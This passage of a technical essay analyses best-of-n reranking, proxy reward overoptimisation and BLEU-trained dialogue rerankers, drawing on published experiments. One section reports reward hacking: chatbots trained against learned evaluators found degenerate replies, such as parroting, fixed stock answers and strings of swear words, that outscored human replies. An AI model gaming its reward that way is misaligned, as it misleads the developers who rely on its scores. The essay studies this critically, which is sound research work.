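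Random rater noise doesn't change the predicted gain in rating points, because it lowers the correlation with the ratings and raises the ratings' SD by the same factor.

### When a larger pool gives worse output

In the linear model, quality keeps rising with n as long as its correlation with the score is positive, but this isn't always true of real rerankers.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) generated n summaries of each post and selected one, either by ROUGE or by a reward model trained on people's choices. As n grew, people's preference for the ROUGE-selected summaries peaked sooner and at a lower level than their preference for the summaries selected by reward models. Each ROUGE-selected summary had the highest actual ROUGE score among the n candidates, so no reranker trained to predict ROUGE could have raised that score further.

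The same researchers measured how often ROUGE and people preferred the same summary in a pair. They agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from the ordinary supervised models, and about 50% of the time, which is chance, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. If ROUGE and quality are jointly normal, an agreement rate a corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(a − ½)), so 57% is a correlation of about 0.22 and 50% is zero. Picking the candidate with the highest ROUGE out of 15 would then raise quality by 0.38 SD on average for the supervised models, but wouldn't raise it for the model trained on human feedback. A correlation that a developer measured on an old generator may therefore be too high for a better one.

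Human ratings for many values of n are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead measured true quality with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of replies. They then used each proxy to select the best of n replies and scored the selected replies with the gold model. As n increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

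The gold score R, measured from its value without selection, followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL divergence measures how far selection moves the distribution of outputs away from the generator's own. For 15 candidates it is 1.77, so its square root, d, is 1.33. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as d grows. Both depend on the proxy. Improvement peaks at d = α/(2β).

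The curve is quite flat near its peak. If a proxy's peak were at 100 candidates, the formula implies that 15 candidates would give 91% of the maximum gain and 1,000 would give 92%. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for pools of up to 60,000.

For large pools, d grows roughly in proportion to m(n), so αd corresponds to the linear model and −βd² is the departure from it. Gao and colleagues point out that if the proxy score were quality plus independent normal noise, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose. They did observe a fall, so that assumption was wrong for their models. The fall could be larger or smaller with human raters, because the gold model is itself a reward model.

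Quality does not always fall as the pool grows. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different shares of their training labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model for the others. As the pool grew, quality hardly fell for any proxy under one gold model but fell for nearly all of them under another. Proxies of similar accuracy could also behave quite differently.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score equal to quality plus a constant is an imperfect proxy that does no harm. Best-of-n always makes the right choice with it because the constant changes every value but not the order. Earlier theory that Wahi reviews allows four patterns as n grows: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Wahi also notes that log n − (n − 1)/n is strictly an upper bound on the KL divergence,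 and a pool full of duplicates moves the output by less than this amount.

### The top of the score range

What matters is how good the candidates with the very highest scores are, which an average correlation can conceal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this exactly. Let u be a candidate's score quantile, so that u = 0.95 means it outscores 95% of what the generator produces for that prompt, and let q(u) be the average quality of candidates at that quantile. The average quality after best-of-n selection is then

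V(n) = ∫ q(u) n u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

The factor n u^(n−1) becomes more concentrated near u = 1 as n grows. With 15 candidates, the winner comes from the top 5% of scores slightly more than half the time. With 64 candidates, it comes from the top 1% about half the time.

If a few of the highest scores go to bad replies, picking the highest-scoring candidate can be worse than picking at random. In an invented example, quality runs from 0 to 1 and equals the score quantile, except that the top 1% of scores all belong to replies with a quality of 0. The correlation between quantile and quality is still 0.94. A random candidate has an average quality of 0.49, and the highest-scoring of 10 averages 0.81. But the highest-scoring of 100 averages only 0.36, because most pools of that size contain at least one worthless reply, which is then selected. Selection does worse than random choice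 once the pool has 69 or more candidates.

Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can start to fall only if q(u) does. They also work out which scoring errors cause a fall when quality is bounded. Normal errors that are independent of quality never do, and output quality keeps approaching the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, which produce extreme values more often, quality levels off below the maximum. With still heavier tails, quality eventually returns to the random-choice baseline, because the highest scores in a huge pool then come mostly from large errors, which are as likely for bad candidates as for good ones.

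Even normally distributed errors can be harmful if their size depends on quality. If a reranker's scores are most erratic for the worst candidates, those candidates will get most of the extreme scores, and the selected candidate can be worse on average than one chosen at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* describes much the same mechanism for right and wrong answers.

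Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 candidates per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of scores contained candidates of below-average correctness. All six were on a programming task. On that task, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing between two candidates, and by 32 the share of correct programs had fallen by 5.9 percentage points. Three other models lowered correctness as soon as they had more than one candidate to choose from. With Starling-7B, for example, correctness fell by 16.5 points between one candidate and 32.

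These were exceptions, and an ordinary accuracy check would have caught most of them. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a smaller pool would help, a model's accuracy at ranking replies worked about as well as their own measure of the top scores. Using labelled answers to choose the pool size also worked. They set the limit on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, where correctness in the six bad combinations was about nine points higher than with all 32 candidates. However, results for one pool size don't reliably show what will happen with larger ones. A reranker that keeps improving up to 32 candidates may still fail at 1,000 if the fault is confined to the top 0.1% of scores.

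### What more training data changes

A reranker with more training data should have a higher correlation with whatever it is learning to predict. Gao and colleagues found that more data gave better gold scores, but they couldn't find a clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is now the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence, the achievable quality gain grows roughly as

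√min(log M, K)

The K part limits every selection method, however good its scores are. When quality is normal with standard deviation σ, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K). For 15 candidates this limit is 1.88σ, slightly more than the 1.74σ that the oracle choice achieves. The log M part limits how much can be learned from the comparisons. Once K passes log M, enlarging the pool does not raise the achievable gain, and selection may start to exploit the proxy's errors.

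To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tried pools of up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the highest gold score for each number of comparisons, M. This peak followed √log M closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse and is ruled out, but log M reached 0.990, so the exact form is less certain for that model. Either way, the peak rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

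Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, looked at how much of the proxy's gain was real. They put both rewards on a common scale and calculated

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

An index of 0 means the gold reward rose as much as the proxy reward, and anything above 1 means the gold reward fell. With 64 candidates, the index averaged 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. If the two rewards vary by similar amounts within a pool, these figures correspond to within-pool correlations of about 0.58, 0.75 and 0.83 under the linear model. Quality still rose on average, even with the weakest proxies, but the proxy reward overstated the rise.

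These experiments are favourable to extra data because the gold model that measured quality had also labelled the training pairs, so a proxy that learned its labels better was bound to get closer to the measured quality. More conversations will make a dialogue reranker trained on BLEU labels better at predicting BLEU, but they won't correct the cases where BLEU gives the worse reply a higher score.

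## A dialogue reranker trained on BLEU: reading its results column by column

Yi and colleagues trained the reranker for their Alexa Prize chatbot on BLEU, then published four other measures alongside it. BLEU nearly doubled, but people who read the replies found them somewhat more engaging and barely more coherent.

### Four evaluators and a small network

The data were 4 million pairs of user messages and chatbot replies from the competition. Yi and colleagues used 80% of the pairs to train the generator, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They trained their four "evaluators", the classifiers that judge the 15 candidates, on yes-or-no labels that people had given to chatbot replies.

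| Evaluator | Share of "yes" labels | Accuracy | MCC | Correlation with ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensible | 80% | 84% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| On topic | 45% | 64% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Interesting | 16% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Continue the conversation | 71% | 75% | 0.32 | 0.30 |

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the correlation between a classifier's answers and the true labels. It is more informative than accuracy when one label is much more common than the other. The "interesting" evaluator is right 83% of the time, but people found only 16% of the replies interesting, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 84% of the time. The correlations in the last column come from a separate check in which annotators gave each of 2,000 replies a single rating from 1 to 5 for how coherent and engaging it was. They compare replies to different messages,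 so they may overstate how well the evaluators separate 15 candidates for the same message.

Yi and colleagues trained the reranker with the max-margin ranking loss on every pair of candidates, ordered by BLEU against the competition chatbot's actual reply. The 20,000 messages from the development data give up to 2.1 million pairs.

The reranker is a network with three layers of 16 units that takes only the four evaluators' outputs as input. It can therefore learn which combinations of the four estimates go with a high BLEU, but not which phrases tend to match the recorded reply. Nothing in the training favors higher estimates, so if interesting replies match the recorded ones less often, the network will learn to rank them lower.

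Yi and colleagues also tried changing the generator itself. They fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training, with an extra term that rewards replies the evaluators rate highly:

new loss = usual loss − λ × (sum of the four evaluators' estimates)

The usual loss measures how badly the generator predicts the recorded reply. They tried several values of the weight λ and kept λ = 10, which gave the highest BLEU on the development data. BLEU is therefore an optimised metric for the fine-tuned generator too, though it was used only to choose λ. In their last system, the fine-tuned generator produces the candidate replies and a reranker chooses among them.

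### From BLEU to the human ratings

BLEU-4 is the ordinary BLEU, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-2 | Distinct-2 | Coherence (1–5) | Engagement (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 5.9 | 5.1 | 0.011 | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| Reranked | 11.6 | 6.3 | 0.017 | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Fine-tuned | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.011 | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Fine-tuned and reranked | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.017 | 2.55 | 2.31 |

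Someone who saw only the BLEU column would conclude that reranking made the chatbot about twice as good and that fine-tuning was hardly worth doing.

ROUGE-2, which was held out, rose by 1.2 points, so the reranker is unlikely to have found a quirk specific to BLEU. But both metrics count word pairs shared with the same recorded reply, so copying that reply raises both scores even if it is poor. The ROUGE-2 gain mostly confirms what BLEU had already indicated, that the chosen replies resemble the recorded ones more closely.

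Distinct-2 doesn't use the recorded reply, so its rise from 0.011 to 0.017 is more independent evidence. A reranker could raise BLEU by choosing the same few stock phrases for every message, and that would normally lower Distinct-2. The rise counts against this explanation, but it isn't evidence that the more varied replies suit the messages they answer.

Four human annotators rated 250 interactions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reranking raised engagement by 0.36 points and coherence by 0.08, but with 250 interactions, the coherence gain may be due to chance. Every system scored below 3, the middle of the scale. The human ratings therefore support a much more modest conclusion than BLEU does. The reranker probably made a dull chatbot more engaging, but it may not have made it more coherent.

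The results for the fine-tuned systems show that the size of a BLEU gain only loosely tracks the size of the gain in human ratings. Reranking the baseline's candidates added 5.7 BLEU points and 0.08 points of coherence. Using the fine-tuned generator with the reranker added only another 0.6 BLEU points, but a further 0.13 points of coherence. BLEU puts the four systems in the same order as both human ratings, so a reader could use it to pick the best one. But a reader who used it to decide which change was worth the effort could easily have dropped the fine-tuning.

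Yi and colleagues give the automatic gains as percentages: 97% for BLEU, 24% for ROUGE-2 and 54% for Distinct-2. Calculated the same way, coherence rose 3% and engagement 20%. These percentages aren't comparable, so they don't show that BLEU exaggerated the engagement gain fivefold. The rating scale starts at 1, and if the annotators had used 0 to 4, the same judgements would give rises of 6% and 45%. The BLEU percentage is large partly because the baseline is low. The same 5.7 points added to a baseline of 30 would be a 19% gain.

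Standard deviations within a pool, the unit used in the earlier calculations, are a better basis for comparison. Yi and colleagues don't report them, so the figures here rest on assumptions. If ratings of candidates for the same message have an SD of one point and the baseline's reply is an average candidate, a perfect choice among 15 would add 1.74 points. The engagement gain of 0.36 would then imply a correlation of about 0.21 between the reranker's score and engagement, and the coherence gain would imply a correlation of about 0.05 with coherence. Halving the assumed SD would double both correlations, but the one for coherence would still be below 0.1.

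This is visible only because Yi and colleagues published human ratings as well as BLEU scores, while many researchers stopped at BLEU. The ratings make their largest number look less impressive. Yi and colleagues wrote that automatic metrics may not be the best way to measure a chatbot's replies, and they suspected that reranking beat fine-tuning on BLEU because the reranker optimised BLEU directly. Their abstract describes a significant improvement in quality on both automatic and human evaluation. For the reranker alone, the human ratings support this more strongly for engagement than for coherence.

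### The Reddit replication and an earlier reranker

Yi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 9 million Reddit comments and their replies. They trained a new generator and a new reranker but kept the evaluators from the Alexa Prize data. BLEU rose from 3.9 to 7.9, ROUGE-2 from 0.6 to 0.8 and Distinct-2 from 0.0047 to 0.0086. They concluded that the evaluators also help to select more coherent and engaging replies in conversations between people. But they have no human ratings for the Reddit replies, and in the Alexa Prize experiment a similar BLEU gain had come with almost no gain in coherence. The replication does show that the rise in BLEU wasn't limited to one dataset.

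The Reddit scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. Any matching sequence of three or four words contains matching word pairs, so BLEU's precisions for those longer sequences shouldn't be much above its precision for pairs. If the outputs are about as long as the references, the precision for pairs is roughly equal to ROUGE-2, which is 0.006 for the baseline. Even if every single word matched, BLEU could then reach only about

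(1 × 0.006 × 0.006 × 0.006)^(1/4) = 0.022

or 2.2 on the 0–100 scale, and outputs of any other length would lower this ceiling. The reported baseline is 3.9. One possible reason is smoothing of the match counts. Another is a handful of long replies that match exactly, since these weigh heavily in BLEU's pooled counts but little in a ROUGE score averaged over replies. If smoothing is the reason, part of the BLEU score is credit for matches that never occurred, and the amount of that credit depends on reply length.

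For comparison, Yi and colleagues cite a score of 5.2 on Twitter conversations from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015). That system also reranks candidates from a beam, combining the probability of the reply given the message, the probability of the message given the reply, and the reply's length. The second term penalises bland replies, because "i don't know" gives almost no clue to what the user said. Li and colleagues used Och's method to find the weights that gave the best BLEU on development data, so they too optimised for BLEU, but with only two weights to adjust.

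The reranker raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and Distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. Five judges compared its reply with the baseline's on each of 1,000 test messages and preferred the reranked replies by an average margin of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). The judges were instructed to prefer specific replies to generic ones, and the method is designed to make replies more specific, so their preference is better evidence of specificity than of overall quality.

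The BLEU scores in the two papers can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues scored the Twitter replies against several references per message, which gives an output more chances to match, while Yi and colleagues used one. Comparing percentage gains doesn't solve this, and percentages can also be miscalculated. Li and colleagues' table for film dialogue lists a rise from 1.28 to 1.44 as a 28.2% gain, but the correct figure is 12.5%.

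### Imitating other chatbots

The references in the main experiment were replies from other Alexa Prize chatbots, which the competition's organisers describe in *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018). Most teams in the first year used rules and templates for some replies, and teams also built modules that looked up replies in collections of dialogue. Templates repeat the same wording, so a generator can easily learn it and raise its BLEU score by reproducing it.

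The replies were often bad, too. By the end of the 2017 semifinals, users had given the 15 bots an average rating of 2.87 out of 5. Ram and colleagues report that analysts found between 20.8% and 28.6% of the replies during the semifinals incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. If Yi and colleagues' references were of similar quality, more than a fifth of them were replies a chatbot shouldn't give. When the recorded reply is irrelevant, a candidate that answers the user properly will usually get a lower BLEU score than one that repeats the mistake.

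How much this matters depends on who wrote the references, and recent evidence suggests that BLEU is far more useful than its reputation implies when the references are good. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two chatbot answers and a user's preference between them. They had other language models write reference answers, then checked how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

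| Method of choosing between two answers | Agreement with users |
| --- | --- |
| BLEU, one reference from a small, weak model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, references from five strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

BLEU came close to a reward model trained on human preferences when its references came from strong models, but did worse than choosing the longer answer when they came from the weak model. Chang and colleagues then trained language models directly on BLEU, and human evaluators judged them about as good as models trained with a reward model. So optimising BLEU can work. The Alexa Prize references were probably closer to the weak model's, but the percentages may not apply to small talk, which allows many more acceptable replies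 than an instruction does.

Even a good reference is only one of the acceptable replies. *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using human labels for the candidate replies. Two of the researchers had also worked on the BLEU-trained reranker. Annotators saw all the replies that an Alexa Prize system had generated for a turn and marked each one as appropriate or not. In the training data, turns with at least one appropriate reply had 2.2 on average, and BLEU against a single recorded reply would have given full credit to at most one of them.

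A ranker trained on these labels put an appropriate reply first 66% of the time, while rankers trained on existing Reddit or technical-support conversations managed about 48%. Most of the advantage came from the bad examples. With one good reply per turn and the labelled bad replies, the ranker scored 63%. When Hedayatnia and colleagues replaced the bad replies with random ones from other conversations, the score dropped to 49%. They didn't test a ranker trained on BLEU, so the study doesn't measure how much BLEU labels hurt performance. It does show that a developer can get better training data from the same kind of pool by paying people to label the replies.

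Imitation of other chatbots can't fully explain the doubled BLEU, however, because BLEU also doubled on Reddit, where the references were forum comments without the Alexa Prize bots' templates.

### What length alone can do

The recorded Alexa Prize replies average about 23 tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks, and BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of any system whose replies are shorter on average. Suppose the baseline's replies average 12 tokens and the reranker's average 15, with the same share of matching sequences:

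BP at 12 tokens = e^(1 − 23/12) = 0.40

BP at 15 tokens = e^(1 − 23/15) = 0.59

BLEU rises by 47%, even though the replies' precision stays the same. At 18.5 tokens the brevity penalty is 0.78, and BLEU is almost twice its value at 12 tokens, which is about the gain that Yi and colleagues found. These output lengths are invented because the paper doesn't report any, and longer replies would rarely keep the same precision. But a few extra words per reply could account for a large part of the BLEU gain.

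The baseline's replies are likely to be short because every additional word multiplies a candidate's probability by a number below one, which favors short candidates when the system chooses the most probable. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) traces falling BLEU in translation to this effect. Wider beams find shorter outputs, and the brevity penalty, which multiplies the score, then falls faster than the length does. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered a Russian-to-English system's score by more than 20 BLEU points. Correcting for length removed nearly all of the loss.

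Yi and colleagues' reranker doesn't receive the generator's probabilities. Choosing replies without them might make the replies longer and raise BLEU, even if the evaluators were useless. The random-choice baseline would show whether this happens, since a randomly drawn candidate also ignores probability. Li and colleagues' results give the idea some support. When they replaced the beam of 200 with greedy search, which keeps only the most likely word at each step, BLEU rose from 4.31 to 4.51 and Distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.148, without any reranking.

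The "movies" example fits this account, though it is only one example. The baseline's "so do you" has three words and the reranker's "who would you want to talk" has six. The recorded reply has 13 words and shares none of them with either candidate.

The reranker could also have made replies shorter. Yi and colleagues trained on pairs ordered by the BLEU of single replies, and Nakov and colleagues found that a similar method produced translations that were too short. The Distinct-2 column makes the direction important. In Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Distinct scores fall sharply as texts get longer, even when the words come from the same distribution. The reason is that common words keep adding to the total but not to the number of different words. With a vocabulary of V equally likely words, the expected number of different words in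 a text of C words is

V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

For V = 30,000, a set of replies totalling 10,000 words would have a Distinct-1 (single-word) score of 0.85. The same number of replies at twice the length would score 0.73, even if the system picked its words in the same way. Liu and colleagues propose dividing the number of different words by this expected number instead of by C. Across ten dialogue systems, the corrected score correlated slightly better with people's judgements of diversity, at 0.70 compared with 0.67 on one dataset and 0.60 compared with 0.56 on another.

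If reranking lengthened the replies, length explains some of the BLEU gain, and variety increased more than Distinct-2 suggests. If it shortened them, BLEU rose despite the brevity penalty, and part of the Distinct-2 gain comes from shorter replies rather than greater variety. Length affects ROUGE-2 in the same direction as BLEU, because a longer reply can cover more of the reference's word pairs. Length can't have inflated both the BLEU and Distinct-2 gains, but without the average lengths, readers can't tell which one to discount.

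The missing check is easy to run. *Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports both ordinary BLEU and BLEU divided by the brevity penalty, which leaves only the precision. In the invented case above, the precision would be the same for both systems, which would show that the whole gain came from length. A system could raise its precision by producing very short outputs, so the precision is useful only beside ordinary BLEU.

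### Evaluators trained on similar human labels

The evaluators may explain why people found the reranked replies more engaging, since neither length nor imitation obviously does. The evaluators for whether a reply was interesting and made people want to continue were trained on human labels, and those qualities are close to the engagement that annotators rated in the final test. The other two evaluators, for whether a reply was comprehensible and on topic, are similarly close to coherence. The reranker's training target was BLEU, but its only information about a reply came from these estimates of human judgement.

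This overlap makes it harder to tell what produced the engagement gain. The gain may be due to the labels behind the evaluators, with the BLEU training adding nothing or even reducing it. But the overlap doesn't inflate the result in the way that reporting BLEU after training on BLEU does. The developer wants to improve people's opinion of the replies, so an evaluator that predicts that opinion well is useful.

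The pattern of gains fits this explanation only partly. The "on topic" evaluator had the highest correlation with human ratings and "interesting" had the lowest MCC, so one would expect coherence to improve more than engagement, but engagement improved more. Perhaps the 15 candidates for each message were about equally coherent, so reranking could do little to improve coherence, while the baseline's engagement score of 1.80 was easy to beat. The "continue the conversation" evaluator may also have favoured questions, as in the "movies" example. Or the annotators may have liked longer replies, as Chatbot Arena's users tend to.

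Yi and colleagues could have helped separate these possibilities by also testing a reranker that had no BLEU training and picked the response with the highest sum of the four evaluators' estimates. They already used that sum when they fine-tuned the generator. If choosing by the sum had raised engagement by about 0.36 but raised BLEU much less, most of the published system's BLEU gain would have had little to do with what the annotators liked.

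## Choosing replies with learned dialogue evaluators

Inflated scores are a greater risk in dialogue than in translation, because many different replies can suit one message. Good translations of a sentence share its meaning and usually many words, but two good replies may share neither. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. The recorded answer is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and a chatbot's answer is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both are sensible, but they share no words, so the chatbot's answer gets a BLEU score of 0.

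### Word overlap against human ratings

Liu and colleagues tested how well such scores match people's judgement on 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu technical-support chats. Each conversation had five possible replies: one written by a person, one from each of three chatbots and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5. The table gives rank correlations between the metrics and the average ratings.

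| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-2 (single words and pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations is statistically significant. But with only 100 replies, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.3, so a weak correlation is still possible. The test was also easier than reranking, where the candidates are much more alike, so these metrics would probably do worse there.

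BLEU-4 scores came almost entirely from smoothing. Only four replies scored above a billionth, and the rest got tiny scores from matches of one or two words. BLEU-1 also varied with length, averaging 0.17 for replies within about six words of the reference's length and 0.10 for the others, while the human ratings hardly differed (2.66 and 2.57).

A metric can also separate systems clearly without measuring quality. On the Ubuntu data, one retrieval chatbot scored 0.650 on the word-vector average and a simpler one scored 0.571, each with a margin of error of 0.003, but the metric had no detectable relationship with people's judgments of Ubuntu replies.

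Liu and colleagues suggested training an evaluator that takes the conversation into account. It could learn either to tell human replies from machine ones or to predict human ratings. They also said that training such an evaluator might be no easier than generating good dialogue.

Researchers soon built such evaluators. ADEM, from 2017, learned from human ratings and still needed a reference. Later evaluators did without the reference, the human ratings or, in the case of USR, both. A developer can use a reference-free evaluator directly as a reranker. But one test of ADEM gave an early sign of trouble, as removing the punctuation from a reply raised its score 64% of the time.

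### Training a chatbot to please its evaluator

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, looked for such weaknesses automatically. They trained Blenderbot, a strong chatbot of the time, by reinforcement learning with the evaluator's score as the reward, which makes replies with higher scores more likely. If only good replies can score highly, this training should improve the chatbot.

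They tested six scores on three conversation datasets: DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues and PersonaChat. Three belong to USR. USR Ret estimates how well a reply fits as the next turn, USR MLM measures how predictable its words are, and USR Full combines the two. ATT is an automatic Turing test trained to recognise human replies. MAUDE is another reference-free evaluator, and BlenderLM is the probability that Blenderbot's language model assigns to the reply.

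Training made the chatbot worse in all 18 combinations of score and dataset. In 13 of them, it ended up giving more or less the same reply whatever the user had said. In three it repeated the conversation back, and in two it filled a template with words from the conversation, such as "i'm not sure if i'd like to" followed by a copied phrase.

With MAUDE as the reward, the chatbot replied to a business conversation with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?", which scored 0.99 out of 1. With USR MLM, the chatbot told a user who had introduced himself as a musician that it was a stay-at-home mom. With ATT, it produced strings of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words.

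The PersonaChat results compare these strategies with human replies. The first column of numbers is each score's correlation with human ratings of ordinary replies. The last column is for copying the conversation, which Deriu and colleagues tried after seeing the parroting.

| Score | Correlation with ratings | Human replies | Strategy found by training | Copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
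| USR Ret | 0.61 | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.925 |
| USR MLM | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.852 | 0.794 |
| USR Full | 0.59 | 7.51 | 7.54 | 8.93 |
| ATT | −0.10 | 0.002 | 0.813 | 0.0001 |
| MAUDE | 0.36 | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.898 |
| BlenderLM | 0.27 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.223 |

Across the three datasets, the strategies scored higher than the human replies in 15 of 18 cases, and plain copying did so in 12. A good correlation with human ratings gave little protection. USR Full had one of the highest correlations, yet copying beat human replies on it in all three datasets. Training failed to find this weakness, the worst in USR Full, and the strategies it did find scored much lower than copying. Deriu and colleagues thought USR Full somewhat more resistant because those strategies did only moderately well on it.

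The correlations are measured on replies by people and ordinary chatbots, which rarely copy the whole conversation. An evaluator can therefore badly misjudge such copying without affecting its correlation.

Two details make the comparison with people less certain. First, on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, the scores listed for human replies are identical to those of a retrieval chatbot on five of the six measures, which may be an error. PersonaChat doesn't have this problem, and the strategies beat the human replies there in five cases out of six. Second, nobody rated the degenerate replies, and some would be passable if used once. "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" suits many of the sad stories in Empathetic Dialogues. It becomes absurd as the answer to every message, but an evaluator that scores one reply at a time cannot penalise the repetition.

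### How far a reranker can go wrong

A reranker can't send a string of asterisks unless the generator produces one. If a generator produces a certain kind of bad reply with probability p, the chance that a pool of n candidates contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an evaluator always gives the highest score to a reply that copies the user. If one candidate in 1,000 is a copy, a chatbot that reranks 15 candidates will send a copy about 1.5% of the time. If one in 20 is a copy, it will send one 54% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the one-in-1,000 fault reaches the user 63% of the time. Reranking can multiply the frequency of a fault by at most the number of candidates, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. Deriu and colleagues updated their chatbot 7,500 times, and each update could make a rewarded behavior more common in the replies used for the next update.

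A developer loses this protection by training the generator on the replies the reranker chose, or by using the evaluator's score to train it, as Yi and colleagues did with their Alexa Prize chatbot.

A reranker is most likely to fail in a less spectacular way. Several of the fixed replies end with an all-purpose question such as "What do you like to do in your free time?", and ordinary generators produce many such questions. If an evaluator scores one highly after any message, the reranker will choose it turn after turn. A rater who sees each reply alone may still find it acceptable.

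The simple statistics that Deriu and colleagues used to sort their results would help to detect this. They counted how often the most common reply occurred, divided the number of different words by the total, and measured how many words each reply shared with the conversation. With these statistics, they could identify the strategy automatically in 72% of cases. A developer can calculate the same statistics for the chosen replies and for candidates drawn at random from the same pools to see what selection has changed.

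### Two rerankers tested on people

BLEU and the other two automatic metrics were poor predictors of which of Hu and colleagues' two booking rerankers people preferred. One reranker is a classifier that estimates whether a candidate reply is good. The other finds the labelled examples most similar to the candidate and counts how many of them are good.

| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Preferred to default reply |
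| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reply | 18.0 | 31.2 | 35.6 | – |
| Classifier | 20.0 | 32.8 | 36.9 | 49.5% |
| Nearest examples | 19.6 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 57.8% |

The classifier scores higher on all three metrics, but when the six participants compared the two rerankers directly, they chose the nearest-examples reranker 55.8% of the time. The metrics share a reference, so their agreement adds little evidence that the classifier is better. Hu and colleagues also calculated the scores after replacing details such as restaurant names and prices with placeholders, so a reply that recommended the wrong restaurant could score as well as one that recommended the right one.

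Each comparison has 600 human judgements, but the participants appear to have judged the same 100 dialogues, so the results are less certain than 600 independent judgements would make them. Adjusting for how much the participants agreed gives 95% intervals of roughly 43–56% for the classifier against the default reply, 52–64% for the nearest-examples reranker against the default reply, and 50–61% for the direct comparison between the two.

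Athena, another Alexa Prize chatbot, had a stronger outside check. It draws candidate replies from many sources, including scripted conversations, a knowledge database and a store of trivia. For *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023) logged the replies available at 2,094 points in real conversations. They and their lab-mates marked the ones they would send, and found no good reply at 19% of these points. They then trained a ranker on these labels.

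The ranker put a good reply first 71% of the time. The best existing evaluator tested, one of the DialogRPT scores, did so 51% of the time. DynaEval, which had done better on other data, did so only 21% of the time. An evaluator's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will choose among a particular chatbot's candidate replies.

In a live test covering 6,358 conversations, replacing the hand-written rules with the trained ranker raised the average user rating from 3.64 to 3.77 out of 5 and the average conversation length from 15.0 to 24.8 turns. The ranker was not trained on either measure, and the users were not the people who had labelled the training data. This is good evidence that the new ranker improved the chatbot, though ratings were optional, so the average rating covers only the users who chose to give one.

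The increase in conversation length is harder to interpret. In the two labelled pools that Harrison and colleagues print, every reply with the top mark asks the user a question, while most of the trivia replies don't. If the ranker learned to prefer questions, conversations would get longer partly because users kept getting questions to answer. The modest rise in ratings is better evidence that people enjoyed the conversations more.

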